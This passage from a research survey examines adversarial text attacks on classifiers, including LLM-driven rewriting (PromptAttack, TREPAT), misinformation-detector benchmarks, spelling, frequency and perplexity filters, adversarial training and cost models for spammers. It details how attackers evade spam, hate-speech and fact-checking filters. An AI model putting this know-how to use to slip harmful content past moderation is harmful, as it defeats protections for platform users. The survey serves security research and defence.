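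*Generating Valid and Natural Adversarial Examples with Large Language Models* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced LLM-Attack, which is close to TextFooler in design. The attack ranks the words of a text by occlusion, then asks a language model, ChatGLM-Pro, for 15 synonyms that fit the sentence. It never changes names or pronouns and changes at most 40% of the words.

They attacked BERT on 500 reviews from each of three datasets. They also ran TextFooler and BAE under LLM-Attack's stricter rules, so that looser rules wouldn't give those two attacks an advantage. The table gives the attack success rates.

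| Attack | MR | IMDB | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler, original rules | 89.8% | 98.7% | 94.9% |
| TextFooler, stricter rules | 31.4% | 76.0% | 66.2% |
| BAE, original rules | 59.2% | 67.5% | 58.8% |
| BAE, stricter rules | 16.2% | 36.4% | 21.4% |
| LLM-Attack | 25.5% | 53.7% | 42.3% |

Two evaluators then read texts from all three attacks under the stricter rules. They gave the correct label to 89.1% of LLM-Attack's texts, 78.3% of TextFooler's and 77.2% of BAE's, compared with 90.2% of the originals. They suspected a computer of altering 13.0% of LLM-Attack's texts, 39.1% of BAE's and 56.5% of TextFooler's. All seven percentages are multiples of 1/92, so they probably come from two evaluators each judging 46 texts per attack. If so, LLM-Attack's texts received just one fewer correct label than the originals. The differences in suspicion are much larger and harder to attribute to chance.

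Better synonyms don't necessarily give the attacker more usable texts. If these ratings held for every successful attack on IMDB, TextFooler would produce a valid adversarial example for about 60% of the reviews it attacked, and LLM-Attack for 48%. But if the text also has to look natural, LLM-Attack does better, because readers would suspect nothing in about 47% of the attacked reviews, compared with 33% for TextFooler.

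### A model that fools itself

*An LLM can Fool Itself* (Xu, Kong and colleagues, 2023) presents PromptAttack, which uses the same language model as classifier and editor. The model receives a text and its correct label, and must rewrite the text so that the meaning stays the same but the model would label it differently. PromptAttack requests nine kinds of small edit, from typos to paraphrases, and keeps the successful version that is most similar to the original.

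The results for individual edits show which of the editor's tasks the model does well. These are success rates against GPT-3.5 on SST film reviews, after automatic filtering:

| Kind of edit | Without examples | With five examples |
|---|---|---|
| Synonyms for one or two words | 1.4% | 6.4% |
| Deletion of one or two words | 4.9% | 6.2% |
| Insertion of one or two neutral words | 21.7% | 33.7% |
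| Paraphrase | 10.4% | 39.2% |
| New sentence structure | 17.6% | 48.9% |

As in BAE and CLARE, insertion beats replacement and deletion when the attack changes only a word or two. In one negative review, the model adds "simply" to "this just felt like it did", and GPT-3.5 then labels the review positive, though no reader would think it had become positive. Showing the model five examples of the edit helps most with paraphrasing and restructuring. The same examples made the smaller Llama 2 7B do worse. It copied the arrows between the original and edited sentences, and the filter rejected many of these texts.

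PromptAttack, with all nine edits available and no examples, succeeded on 56.0% of the SST reviews that GPT-3.5 had labelled correctly. Without the filter, it would have succeeded on 89.2%. For edits to letters and words, the filter allows changes to at most 15% of the words. It also requires a minimum BERTScore, a similarity measure that pairs each word in one text with the closest word in the other. Xu and colleagues set this minimum at the average score of the examples in Adversarial GLUE, which people had checked. But BERTScore, like spaCy's score, can stay high when one altered word changes the meaning.

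### Cutting rewrites into small pieces

Classifiers that detect misinformation are a more realistic target, because people who spread false claims have a reason to rewrite them. Przybyła, Shvets and Saggion (2023), in *Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment*, introduced BODEGA, a benchmark for attacks on such classifiers. It gives each edited text a score between 0 and 1:

BODEGA score = confusion × semantic similarity × character similarity

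Confusion is 1 if the label changes and 0 if it doesn't. A program called BLEURT estimates semantic similarity, which is how close the two texts are in meaning. Character similarity depends on how many letters the attacker inserted, deleted or replaced. A text that changes the label, with a semantic similarity of 0.82 and a character similarity of 0.92, scores 1 × 0.82 × 0.92, or about 0.75.

*Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models* uses BODEGA to test whether rewriting works with only 50 queries per text. Its attack, TREPAT, splits the text into sentences or phrases, asks a language model to rephrase each one, and breaks every rephrasing into separate changes. If the model turns "The recent rise of food prices is resulting in widespread discontent" into "The recent surge in food prices has caused widespread unease", TREPAT finds three changes: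 "surge in" for "rise of", "has caused" for "is resulting in", and "unease" for "discontent". It tries these separately and in combination, keeping the five versions that most reduce the classifier's confidence in the original label.

This lets TREPAT use a model's phrasing without accepting a whole rewrite, and one change can span several words. But TREPAT discards any change that only adds or only deletes words, because these often result from the model moving text within the sentence. It therefore can't insert a clause as Liang and colleagues did.

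The table shows the share of texts whose label changed when the target was BERT. "Whole rewrites" is a simpler version of TREPAT that tests each rephrasing without breaking it up.

| Task and average length | BERT-Attack | BERT-Attack, random word order | TREPAT | Whole rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Propaganda, 24 words | 34.6% | 34.6% | 38.7% | 56.3% |
| Fact-checking, 41 words | 30.9% | 16.8% | 44.4% | 64.4% |
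| Rumours, 320 words | 5.3% | 6.3% | 14.2% | 17.1% |
| Partisan news, 709 words | 0% | 11.0% | 18.5% | 30.0% |

TREPAT needed between 28 and 45 queries per text on average. The main tests used OLMo, a language model with seven billion parameters, but model size made little difference to attack quality. In preliminary tests of six models, one with only a billion parameters had the best BODEGA score on both tasks with long texts. On all four tasks, asking the model for a more informal style worked better than asking for a plain paraphrase.

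Two linguists compared TREPAT's successful attacks with those of the best rival for each task and classifier. When they had a preference, they chose TREPAT's version for meaning in 64% to 75% of cases, depending on the task. They chose it for naturalness in only 40% to 59%, and it lost on fact-checking. On texts that both linguists read, they agreed on 75% of clear choices about meaning and 63% about naturalness, where guessing would give 50%. The comparison shows that TREPAT preserves meaning better than its rivals, but not how often its versions keep the original meaning.

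A language model also fails in some new ways. BERT-Attack gave Sleipnir, the horse of Norse myth, six legs instead of eight, which is fluent but false. TREPAT changed "eight legs" to "eight hooves!", which is true but odd. It also wrote "american 1986 american movie", perhaps because it combined changes from different places. Language models also tend to replace crude or offensive wording with euphemisms, which fit badly into the angry posts that often carry misinformation.

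### Whether gradients still matter

None of these three attacks computes a gradient. LLM-Attack uses occlusion, TREPAT uses the classifier's confidence, and PromptAttack uses only the label. It is more useful to ask how much any guidance about *where* to edit still helps once a language model supplies the wording.

The version of BERT-Attack that ranks words by occlusion succeeded nearly twice as often as the other version on 41-word texts, but it never succeeded on news articles because it used up all 50 queries before making an edit. A gradient ranking would avoid this problem, since an attacker with a private copy of the classifier can compute it without querying the real one. Although the experiment did not test this, tight query limits should make gradients more useful, but only to an attacker who has such a copy.

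Whole rewrites, which get no guidance in choosing words, changed more labels than TREPAT on all four tasks and against all four classifiers. They also changed the text much more. On propaganda sentences, their average semantic similarity to the originals was 0.54, compared with 0.71 for TREPAT. As in Berger and colleagues' test of word rankings, guidance mainly keeps the edits small.

*Agentic Adversarial Rewriting Exposes Architectural Vulnerabilities in Black-Box NLP Pipelines* (Bethany, Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that gets even less information. It rewrites whole claims to mislead fact-checking systems, using ten queries per claim that each return only a true-or-false verdict. Against systems built on large language models, it succeeded on 20% to 40% of claims. A version that didn't use the verdicts to refine its instructions succeeded on 15% to 36%. Attacks that swap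 words or letters succeeded on at most 3.9%, but Bethany and colleagues don't treat the comparison as equal, because those attacks need confidence scores and so had to search for their edits on a substitute model.

Liang and colleagues' attack also used gradients to find words to insert. A language model can probably guess that "movie" will suggest a film, but not that "zoning tapping fiennes" will make a review look negative. LLM-Attack, PromptAttack and TREPAT don't give the model a list of hot training phrases, so their results can't show whether such a list would help it write better insertions.

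### When people and scores disagree

In 2024, six teams competed to attack misinformation classifiers in a contest that used BODEGA. For *Overview of the CLEF-2024 CheckThat! Lab Task 6*, Przybyła, Wu and colleagues (2024) also had people judge 100 successful texts from each team. The texts came from the fact-checking task, where the target was a RoBERTa classifier trained on adversarial examples. One participant and one organiser judged each text, and another organiser settled disagreements.

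| Team and main kind of edit | Label changed | Semantic similarity | BODEGA score | People: meaning preserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SINAI, look-alike characters | 50% | 0.89 | 0.44 | 99% |
| MMU_NLP, look-alike characters and similar words | 68% | 0.78 | 0.51 | 96% |
| TurQUaz, look-alike characters and split words | 100% | 0.75 | 0.71 | 62% |
| Palöri, word replacement | 100% | 0.68 | 0.66 | 14% |
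| OpenFact, mainly word replacement | 100% | 0.82 | 0.80 | 11% |
| TextTrojaners, word replacement and deletion | 100% | 0.84 | 0.82 | 7% |

People ranked the attacks in nearly the reverse of the automatic order, partly because the BODEGA score rewards a high success rate, while people saw only successful attacks. But the semantic scores are also misleading. BLEURT rated the texts that TextTrojaners produced with BeamAttack above MMU_NLP's, even though people found that very few of the BeamAttack texts kept their meaning. Multiplying the success rate by the human rating puts MMU_NLP first, at about 65%, and TextTrojaners last.

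Fact-checking is an especially hard test for word replacement. Changing 1990 to 1991 barely affects a similarity score but changes the claim, whereas the same edit would do little harm to a film review. Przybyła and colleagues also point out that their judges rated only meaning, while real readers might distrust a post full of strangely shaped letters.

TurQUaz used Llama 3 and Mistral to paraphrase texts, to pick words to change, and to write adversarial examples that a second model checked. None of these methods did better than the team's character edits. The BODEGA score may have disadvantaged paraphrases because it penalises every changed letter. In TREPAT's propaganda test, whole rewrites had an average character similarity of 0.46, so even a rewrite that kept the exact meaning would typically score at most 0.46.

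### Language models as judges of meaning

Language models can compare whole statements, so they might notice a changed date that a similarity score misses. Sharma and colleagues ask a model whether the original implies the rewrite *and* the rewrite implies the original:

Eq(q, q′) = Entail(q ⇒ q′) ∧ Entail(q′ ⇒ q)

The test requires the original and the edited text to imply each other, so it rejects the entry that puts the Lionceau in a Cameron Crowe film. That entry still implies everything in the original, but the original doesn't imply the film role. The test would also reject the true clause about YG Entertainment, because the original entry doesn't contain that fact. A filter this strict suits paraphrases, but it rules out nearly all the insertions in Liang and colleagues' attack. An attacker who wants to keep them needs a looser test that checks only whether the text still serves its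 purpose for the reader.

Sharma and colleagues apply this test to the finished rewrites. Attacks that try thousands of candidates use a faster similarity score during the search, because running the judge on each one would take too long.

A judge like this is useful only if it agrees with people, and people don't always agree with one another. For the CheckThat! contest, Przybyła and colleagues report an agreement score of 0.52 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect) between the first two people who judged each text. In LLM-Attack's evaluation, GPT-4 and the human evaluators favoured the same attack for naturalness, but this doesn't show how often they agreed about individual texts.

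A language model that usually judges rewrites correctly can still pass many that change the meaning. Suppose 100 rewrites fool a classifier and only 20 keep the original meaning, since changing the meaning is an easy way to change a label. A judge that is right 90% of the time would pass 18 of the 20 good rewrites and 8 of the 80 bad ones, so about 31% of the texts that pass would be invalid. The share could be higher if the same model writes and judges the rewrites, because a model that mistakes a phrase for a synonym when writing will probably accept it when judging.

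Using a different model as the judge may not solve this. In PromptAttack, GPT-3.5 wrote texts to fool itself, and they succeeded 48.3% of the time on average across six tasks. The same texts fooled Llama 2 7B 64.9% of the time and Llama 2 13B 73.8% of the time. These models labeled the texts rather than comparing them with the originals, but the result shows that different models can share weaknesses.

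A judge that is easy to fool can also make an attack look worse than it is. *LBA* (2026) uses GPT-4o to evaluate five word-replacement attacks on BERT. GPT-4o labelled 91.5% of the original MR reviews correctly, but its consistency score for the edited reviews was only 61% to 66%. This score is apparently the share of edited reviews that GPT-4o gave the original label. Either the edits changed what the reviews meant, or they misled GPT-4o as well as BERT, and only human readers can tell which happened.

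*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) proposes a statistical test for deciding when a language model can replace human annotators. For adversarial examples, the test would have to use texts produced by the attack, because a judge that does well on ordinary paraphrases may do much worse on rewrites that a search has selected because they get past the judge.

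## Filters and retraining against edited text

A company that runs a spam filter can't pay people to check every message for tampering. It can automatically screen messages for traces of editing, or retrain its classifier on edited texts so that the edits stop working. Researchers have tested both defences mainly on program-made edits, which tend to leave misspellings, rare synonyms and odd wording.

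### Correcting the spelling

Ren and colleagues left typos out of PWWS because they thought a spell check would easily remove them. Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019), in *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*, tested how well spell checking works on SST film reviews. Their attacker could add, drop, swap or mistype one letter inside a word, but could not change first or last letters, short words or very common words. The attacker tried every such edit until one worked, which cut BERT's accuracy from 90.3% to 45.8%.

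Their defence is a second network that predicts the intended words and passes the corrected sentence to the classifier. For each word, it receives the first letter, the last letter and a count of the letters in between, so "film" and "flim" give it the same input. With this defence, BERT's accuracy was 88.3% when the attacker could only swap letters, 81.1% when they could only drop one, and 78.0% when they could only add one. An attacker who could choose any kind of edit reduced it to 75%. Spelling correction recovered about two thirds of the lost accuracy, but one misspelling per review still lowered accuracy by 15 points, so "easily" is too strong.

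A corrector that gets more words right doesn't always protect the classifier better. Pruthi and colleagues also measure the corrector's *sensitivity*, which is the number of different outputs an attacker can produce divided by the number of misspellings tried. If 100 misspellings of a review lead to only 20 different corrected sentences, the sensitivity is 0.2, and the attacker has 20 chances to fool the classifier instead of 100. Sensitivity also explains why classifiers that read characters or parts of words were easier to fool than those that read whole words. A whole-word classifier treats most misspellings as the same unknown word.

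Pruthi and colleagues' test doesn't cover some of the edits in earlier sections. HotFlip's "mooP" changes a last letter, "whiner" is a real word, and "Cast1e" uses a look-alike character. A program could replace the digit with the letter it resembles, but the same rule would damage a product name such as DR-Z400.

Correcting everything also causes problems for honest writers. Sperduti and Moreo (2025), in *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing*, point out that a word often has no single correct form to restore, as with "labor" and "labour", and that correction can remove traces of dialect that a program needs for its task.

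### Replacing rare words

Synonym attacks insert correctly spelled words, but these are usually rarer than the words they replace. *Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples* (Mozes, Stenetorp and colleagues, 2020) compared how often the old and new words occur in the classifier's training texts. When PWWS attacked RoBERTa on IMDB reviews, the average natural logarithm of this frequency fell from 6.9 to 4.4, which makes the new words about twelve times rarer. On the shorter reviews in SST, the new words were about seven times rarer, but only about twice as rare after excluding words that never occur in the training texts, so those words account for much of the drop.

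Their filter reverses the attack:

1. Select every word whose log frequency in the training texts is below a threshold δ.
2. Collect the word's synonyms from WordNet and its six to eight nearest neighbours in a table of word vectors. Replace it with the most frequent of these, provided that this is more frequent than the word itself.
3. Run the classifier on the original text X and the new text X′. Flag X as edited if f(X)ᵧ − f(X′)ᵧ > γ, where y is the label that the classifier gave to X, f(·)ᵧ is its confidence in that label, and γ is a second threshold.

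In one SST review, PWWS changes "a smart sweet and playful romantic comedy" to "a impertinent odoriferous and playful romantic comedy", and RoBERTa labels it negative with 56.3% confidence. The filter happens to restore both original words. RoBERTa then labels the review positive with 99.9% confidence, so its confidence in "negative" drops by 56.2 points.

Mozes and colleagues chose δ by testing the filter on edited texts from a simple synonym attack. They set γ so that the filter flagged at most 10% of the unedited reviews in a validation set. These are the results for RoBERTa, where "simple" is the attack they used for choosing δ:

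| Reviews and attack | Accuracy under attack | Accuracy after substitution | Edited texts flagged | Unedited texts flagged | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, simple | 41.5% | 85.9% | 92.0% | 9.3% | 91.4% |
| IMDB, genetic | 47.7% | 80.6% | 81.5% | 9.3% | 85.4% |
| IMDB, PWWS | 41.0% | 75.4% | 76.4% | 9.3% | 82.3% |
| SST, simple | 68.9% | 84.8% | 74.7% | 11.4% | 80.3% |
| SST, genetic | 40.8% | 61.7% | 57.0% | 11.4% | 67.7% |
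| SST, PWWS | 57.4% | 78.2% | 65.6% | 11.4% | 74.2% |

The F1 score combines the share of edited texts that the filter flags with the share of its flags that are correct. It depends on how common edited texts are, and they made up half of this test. If only 10 of 1,000 IMDB reviews were PWWS edits, the filter would flag about 8 of them and 92 unedited reviews. A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but misses more attacks. At a false alarm rate of 1% or 5%, the filter caught between 33.6% and 90.0% of the edited IMDB reviews, depending on the attack.

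An operator could avoid the problem by replacing rare words with common ones in every text, without flagging any. This lowered RoBERTa's accuracy by only 0.2 points on unedited IMDB reviews and 1.8 on SST. The filter may work less well against other attacks, though, because PWWS and the simple attack both take their synonyms from WordNet, which is also a source of the filter's replacements.

### Measuring perplexity

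A perplexity filter flags text that a language model finds improbable. For a text of n words, the perplexity is

PPL = exp(−(1/n) · Σᵢ log p(wᵢ | w₁, ..., wᵢ₋₁))

where p is the probability that the language model gives to each word after reading the words before it. If every word has a probability of 1/50, the perplexity is 50.

Averaging perplexity over a whole text can hide a short nonsense phrase. For illustration, suppose an attacker puts a universal trigger of three words, each with a probability of 1/100,000, in front of a review with a perplexity of 50. The perplexity of a 20-word review rises to 135, which is easy to notice, but that of a 300-word review rises only to 54. Measuring perplexity in short stretches solves this, because the first 11 words, including the trigger, have a perplexity of about 400.

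A fluent edit raises perplexity much less. If one word in the 20-word review becomes ten times less probable, the perplexity rises only from 50 to 56, and ordinary reviews probably differ from one another by more than that. Nguyen-Son and colleagues describe a similar problem for detectors that compare word usage, because recent attacks change so few words that the edited text looks much like the original. TextGrad and GBDA make fluency part of their search, so a perplexity filter should catch their edits less often than TextFooler's.

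### What a hand-written clause leaves behind

Liang and colleagues invented a sentence that puts the Lionceau aircraft in a Cameron Crowe film. A spelling corrector would find no errors in it, except perhaps the names. A frequency filter might replace "Lionceau" or "Crowe", but it would probably keep the hot training phrases that changed the label, such as "movie" and "directed by", because they occur often enough in entries on films to pass any sensible threshold.

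The sentence is also grammatical, so its perplexity should be fairly ordinary. A mention of a film is unexpected in an entry about an aircraft, but encyclopedia entries are full of names and numbers that a language model can't predict either. The clause about YG Entertainment should be even harder to detect, because a company description fits after a company's name. Only the typos and look-alike characters in the 26 edited texts would be obvious targets for these filters.

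This prediction seems to be untested. Liang and colleagues tried no filters on their texts. The closest evidence is in *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*, which ran a grammar checker on the crowdworkers' edits but no frequency or perplexity filter. PSO added errors to only 22% of its reviews, fewer than people did, so human edits don't always introduce the fewest errors. But people chose much more common substitutes than TextFooler did, so a frequency filter would probably catch fewer of the human edits. The crowdworkers could only swap words, so these results don't cover inserted clauses.

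A defence that doesn't depend on the wording might do better. Nguyen-Son and colleagues compare the probabilities from five different classifiers, expecting that an edit designed for one won't fool the rest. In one negative IMDB review, PWWS replaces "script" with "hand" and "ace" with "genius". The attacked network's probability for "negative" falls from 0.87 to 0.32, while the other four classifiers stay between 0.67 and 0.89. A small network trained on such gaps identifies the misled classifier, and the defence uses the average of the other four.

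This raised accuracy on IMDB reviews edited by PWWS from 22.9% to 94.0%. But much of the improvement may come from the quality of the other four classifiers. One of them, a large version of RoBERTa, classifies 96.5% of unedited reviews correctly, compared with 88.8% for the attacked network, so the operator could have used RoBERTa instead.

It is also unclear whether the classifiers would disagree about a hand-written clause. If they all learned from the same encyclopedia that "directed by" suggests a film, they could all make the same mistake. Ren and colleagues found that synonym edits made against one network also reduced the accuracy of three others trained on the same reviews.

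### Retraining on edited texts

Retraining, usually called *adversarial training*, adds edited texts to the training set with their original labels. In *Towards Crafting Text Adversarial Samples*, Samanta and Mehta ran their attack on the training texts, retrained the network on the results, and measured its accuracy on the test texts:

| Texts | Network | Accuracy on original test texts | Accuracy on edited test texts |
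|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | Before retraining | 74.53% | 32.55% |
| IMDB | After retraining | 78.00% | 78.46% |
| Twitter | Before retraining | 63.43% | 50.10% |
| Twitter | After retraining | 61.68% | 60.07% |

On IMDB, the retrained network does slightly better on edited reviews than on unedited ones. But judging by the description, Samanta and Mehta tested both networks on the same edited reviews, which the program had made to fool the original network. The table therefore shows only that the old edits stopped working. To find out whether the retrained network is harder to attack, they would have had to run the program again on that network.

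Retraining helped much less when Pruthi and colleagues measured accuracy against an attacker who searches for the worst misspelling. A single letter swap reduced BERT's accuracy from 90.3% to 64.1%, and retraining raised it only to 69.2%. The classifiers and edits differ too much to compare these figures directly with Samanta and Mehta's, but their 78% may well not hold against a new search.

Ren and colleagues used PWWS to generate 4,000 adversarial examples from IMDB training reviews and added them to the training set in stages. Accuracy improved on both the original and the edited test reviews, and robustness kept rising as they added more examples. They tested the retrained network on edits from several methods, but all of them choose from the same WordNet synonyms.

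Such gains may not carry over to a different attack because the network learns only from the edits in its training data. After training on positive reviews in which "laughable" replaces "funny", it may treat "laughable" as weaker evidence of a negative review. That won't teach it to ignore a remark that other people might find an iPod "awesome and amazing", which requires distinguishing the reviewer's opinion from other people's. Samanta and Mehta had three sets of edited IMDB reviews, one from TextFool and two from their own program, with and without genre keywords. They could have trained on one set and tested on another, but they report results only for matching sets.

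Nguyen-Son and colleagues say that defences which require retraining are "sensitive to a new kind of adversarial text". Results from the CheckThat! contest support this, since most teams changed the label of every text even though the target classifier had been trained on adversarial examples. But most of those teams usually changed the meaning as well, so retraining may force an attacker to make more damaging edits even when it doesn't prevent the wrong label.

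A defender training on hand-written clauses would need a great many, which is one reason Liang and colleagues wanted to automate the editing. Their 26 texts would make up only about one in 21,500 of the DBpedia training texts, too few to have much effect. Ren and colleagues' 4,000 examples equal 16% of the IMDB training set. The same share of DBpedia would be about 90,000 texts. At 15 minutes each, one editor working full time would need more than ten years to produce them. The examples would also have to vary a lot, or the network might learn the habits of a few editors.

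### When the attacker knows about the filter

An attacker who knows which filter is in use can reject any edit it would flag and try another. Samanta and Mehta did this in 2017 when they allowed only typos that a spell checker would accept. Attackers can also use perplexity, as defenders do. In their version of the genetic attack, Mozes and colleagues themselves used GPT-2 to measure perplexity in the few words around each replacement.

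Most of the detection rates above are for attackers who don't adapt to the defense. Mozes and colleagues ran their filter on texts produced by attacks on an unprotected classifier, and Nguyen-Son and colleagues also used texts designed to fool a single classifier. Pruthi and colleagues' 75% comes from a harder test, because their attacker tries each misspelling on the spelling corrector and the classifier together.

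Attackers could try to hide their edits from the frequency filter by using only substitutes as frequent as the original words. When Mozes and colleagues tested this restriction in a preliminary experiment, the attacks became much weaker because they had fewer words to choose from. The researchers left open whether the filter would catch the edits that still worked.

Recent evidence comes mainly from attacks on large language models. Attackers can adapt to perplexity filters by searching for fluent strings, as in *Greedy Coordinate Diffusion* (2026). *Snare* (2026) shows an attacker adapting to retraining. The old strings rarely worked on a copy of the model with additional defensive training, but a new search on that copy found others that did.

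## How automation changes the threat

An attacker who works as Liang and colleagues did pays once to search the training set for hot phrases and then again to edit each text. The total time for n texts is

T(n) = F + c · n

where F is the time for the search and c is the editing time per text. At 15 minutes each, 10 texts take 2.5 hours to edit and 10,000 take 2,500 hours, which is more than a year of full-time work for one person. Automation mainly reduces c. How much this helps depends on how many different texts the attacker needs and who has to believe them.

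### Who can afford 15 minutes per text

F is just computing time. An attacker who wants one particular wrong label has to search a single class, which took about eight hours for DBpedia. Only the human labour grows with the size of the attack.

Fifteen minutes of editing is little work for someone with a single fraudulent document. A spammer who sends one edited template 10,000 times also spends only 15 minutes, or less than a tenth of a second per message. Editing takes the full 2,500 hours only if the spammer needs 10,000 different texts.

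Many attackers will be somewhere in between, because a filter can learn to recognise a template. If the filter blocks each template after m copies, the editing time for n messages is c · n/m. With 10,000 messages and a filter that reacts after 500 copies (a figure chosen only for illustration), the spammer needs 20 templates and five hours. If the filter reacts after 10 copies, that rises to 1,000 templates and 250 hours. A defender can therefore greatly increase the time spent on hand-editing by spotting repeats quickly, without detecting the edits themselves.

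Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, makes a similar point in a discussion quoted in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022). He says the expensive part of cybercrime is building a tool that produces many different attacks with "no obvious watermarks", meaning no shared traits that give them away, rather than optimising an adversarial example.

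Some attackers could pay for even 2,500 hours of editing. Stein, Chen and Mangla's *Facebook Immune System* describes the spammers and phishers who attack Facebook as "well-funded, with full-time skilled labor". Fifteen full-time editors could finish 10,000 texts in about a month. At an assumed wage of $10 an hour, each text would cost $2.50 to edit, so it would have to earn more than that. A fraud that brings in thousands of dollars per victim could easily cover this, but an advertisement that almost everyone ignores probably couldn't.

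Researchers rarely report how much money or human effort an attack takes, so even Liang and colleagues' rough figure of 15 minutes is unusual. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 88 papers on attacks and defences from four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Only three gave any cost in money, and none counted human effort.

### How many automatic edits are usable

An automatic attack cuts c to seconds. At BERT-Attack's 16 seconds per review, 10,000 texts take about 44 hours of computing. But some of the texts that fool the classifier are invalid or look tampered with. If an attacker needs texts that are both valid and natural, the cost of each usable one is

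c / (s · u)

where s is the attack success rate and u is the share of successful texts that people would accept.

The survey by Dyrmishi and colleagues gives limits for u. Readers gave 71.86% of the edited texts their original label, and they didn't suspect 39.67% of them. The paper reports these two rates separately, without the share of texts that passed both tests. Imagine 10,000 edited texts, of which 7,186 keep their label and 3,967 raise no suspicion. Those numbers add up to 11,153, so at least 1,153 texts must be in both groups. At most, all 3,967 unsuspected texts also keep their label. In general, if V is the share of valid texts and N the share of natural ones,

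V + N − 1 ≤ u ≤ the smaller of V and N

(with zero as the lower limit if V + N − 1 is negative). Here that means u lies between 11.5% and 39.7%.

Multiplying the two rates gives 28.5%, but this estimate of u is correct only if validity and suspicion are independent, and they probably aren't. If readers also mislabelled the unclear texts that made them suspicious, the same texts would tend to fail both tests, and u would be above 28.5%. The results for BAE and CLARE suggest the opposite relationship, since their texts were the least valid but looked less suspicious than most. If that pattern also holds for individual texts, u would be below 28.5%. Dyrmishi and colleagues have released the participants' answers, so someone could count the overlap directly.

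The same calculation gives 67.4% to 78.6% for the unedited texts, so genuine reviews wouldn't score 100% either. This range doesn't overlap with the one for the edited texts, so the edits reduced the share of acceptable texts wherever the true values lie. The attacks also differ a lot, with u between 37.7% and 53.5% for FGA, but at most 31.5% for PSO, where it could be zero.

To get 10,000 usable texts, an attacker would need between about 25,000 and 87,000 that fool the classifier. At 16 seconds each, that is 112 to 385 hours of computing. Sorting the usable texts from the rest is harder because the program can't do it reliably. If a person took 30 seconds to read each one (again an assumption), the sorting would take 210 to 720 hours, or between 8% and 29% of the time needed to edit 10,000 texts by hand. Without a reliable automatic check, a person would therefore still have to read every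 text, though not edit it. An attacker who doesn't mind sending unusable texts too can skip this work, which again favours bulk spam over careful fraud.

These figures are only a rough guide, because the survey's texts were short and probably more heavily edited than usual.

### When fluent rewriting is cheap

A language model reduces both F and the editing time per text. The rewriting loops that researchers have tested need no hot phrases, so F shrinks to the time it takes to write and try out the instructions. Editing each text takes only as long as the model needs to write its versions.

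The usable share, u, also seems to rise. The same calculation puts it between 76.1% and 87.0% for LLM-Attack, using the ratings of its two evaluators, and between 21.8% and 43.5% for TextFooler.

Once writing is nearly free, testing the texts on the filter becomes the main expense. The cost per usable text is then

(m + k · q) / (s · u)

where m is the cost of computing, q is the number of tests per text, and k is the cost of one test. For a private copy of a classifier, k is almost zero. For a deployed filter, k includes the risk that the operator notices the tests and blocks the account. Bethany and colleagues' attack on fact-checking systems, for example, took 25 to 50 verdicts per success, before anyone checked whether the claim still meant the same.

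A spammer can also avoid testing by asking a language model for 10,000 versions of an advertisement and sending them all. If the filter stops 99% of them, 100 still get through, and the spammer needs no gradients, training texts or feedback. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) describes the same kind of attack on systems that detect network intrusions. It cites earlier work arguing that the most practical attacks are simple changes made without knowledge of the target model or queries to it.

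Automated rewriting therefore changes little for a person with one fraudulent document, who could already spend 15 minutes on it. It helps bulk senders most, because it supplies the variety that Berlin called expensive. That variety may be imperfect, since a model that favours certain phrases could leave patterns that a filter can learn.

### What a real attacker needs

All these costs depend on which texts count as usable, and researchers disagree about that. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, ask anyone who claims to study security to state what the attacker wants, knows and is free to change. They distinguish five sets of rules:

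| What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|
| A given input, with changes that nobody can detect | No convincing case found |
| A given input, with any change that keeps its content | An illegal stream of a boxing match |
| Anything that looks genuine to people | A disguise that must fool a face-recognition camera without alarming guards |
| Anything that carries the required content | Email spam, malware |
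| Anything at all | Unlocking a stolen phone that uses face recognition |

People watching the boxing match will put up with odd cropping or a strange border. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product that an attacker could threaten only with undetectable changes and found none. Less visible changes often help an attacker, for example by letting an attack go unnoticed for longer, but obvious ones may still work.

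Their table of rules also shows an oddity in Liang and colleagues' attack. Its editors start from a given text and must both keep its content and avoid suspicion, which combines the second and third rows. A spammer belongs in the fourth row and can write a new advertisement instead of repairing one that the filter blocked.

In *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022) describe an attacker who wants to post an offensive message, has no training in language processing, and learns only whether the message got through. Because this attacker has no reason to hide the changes, Chen and colleagues rank fooling the detector, preserving the harmful meaning and using few queries above small changes and fluent text. They would give up fluency only where it conflicts with those main goals, because spam and fake news get more of the response the attacker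 wants when they read naturally.

Dyrmishi and colleagues argue that fake news, hate speech, spam and phishing must still influence people after passing the filter, so a text that readers misunderstand or distrust fails. Their example is a fake news story that a program edited to mention "Donald Hobo". A detector may let it through, but few readers would believe it.

Both sides want the edited text to be valid. They disagree only about naturalness, and that disagreement depends largely on what text the attacker is sending. Apruzzese and colleagues address a separate issue, how the attacker finds the edits. They argue that attackers choose the easiest method that works, usually guesswork. Gilmer and colleagues make the same point with a stop sign. An attacker could design subtle stickers to fool a self-driving car, but knocking the sign over is much easier.

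### Spam, hate speech and fake reviews

Chen and colleagues built an attack called ROCKET from tricks that ordinary users can apply. It puts a space or an extra character into a word, deletes, swaps or substitutes letters, and adds distracting words at the start or end of the text. To find the distracting words, it counts which words occur more often in texts with the label the attacker wants, such as legitimate email, and a person picks ones that don't interfere with the message. These words are a simpler version of the hot training phrases, chosen without gradients and added without trying to fit them into a sentence.

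ROCKET and several research attacks were tested on five kinds of harmful or sensitive text. The last column divides the number of queries per text by the success rate. This calculation assumes that the reported averages include failed attempts.

| Texts | Attack | Attack success rate | Queries per text | Queries per success, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam emails | BERT-Attack | 2.2% | 4,336 | 197,000 |
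| Spam emails | ROCKET | 1.1% | 60 | 5,500 |
| Hateful or offensive tweets | BERT-Attack | 56.8% | 139 | 245 |
| Hateful or offensive tweets | ROCKET | 72.4% | 19 | 26 |
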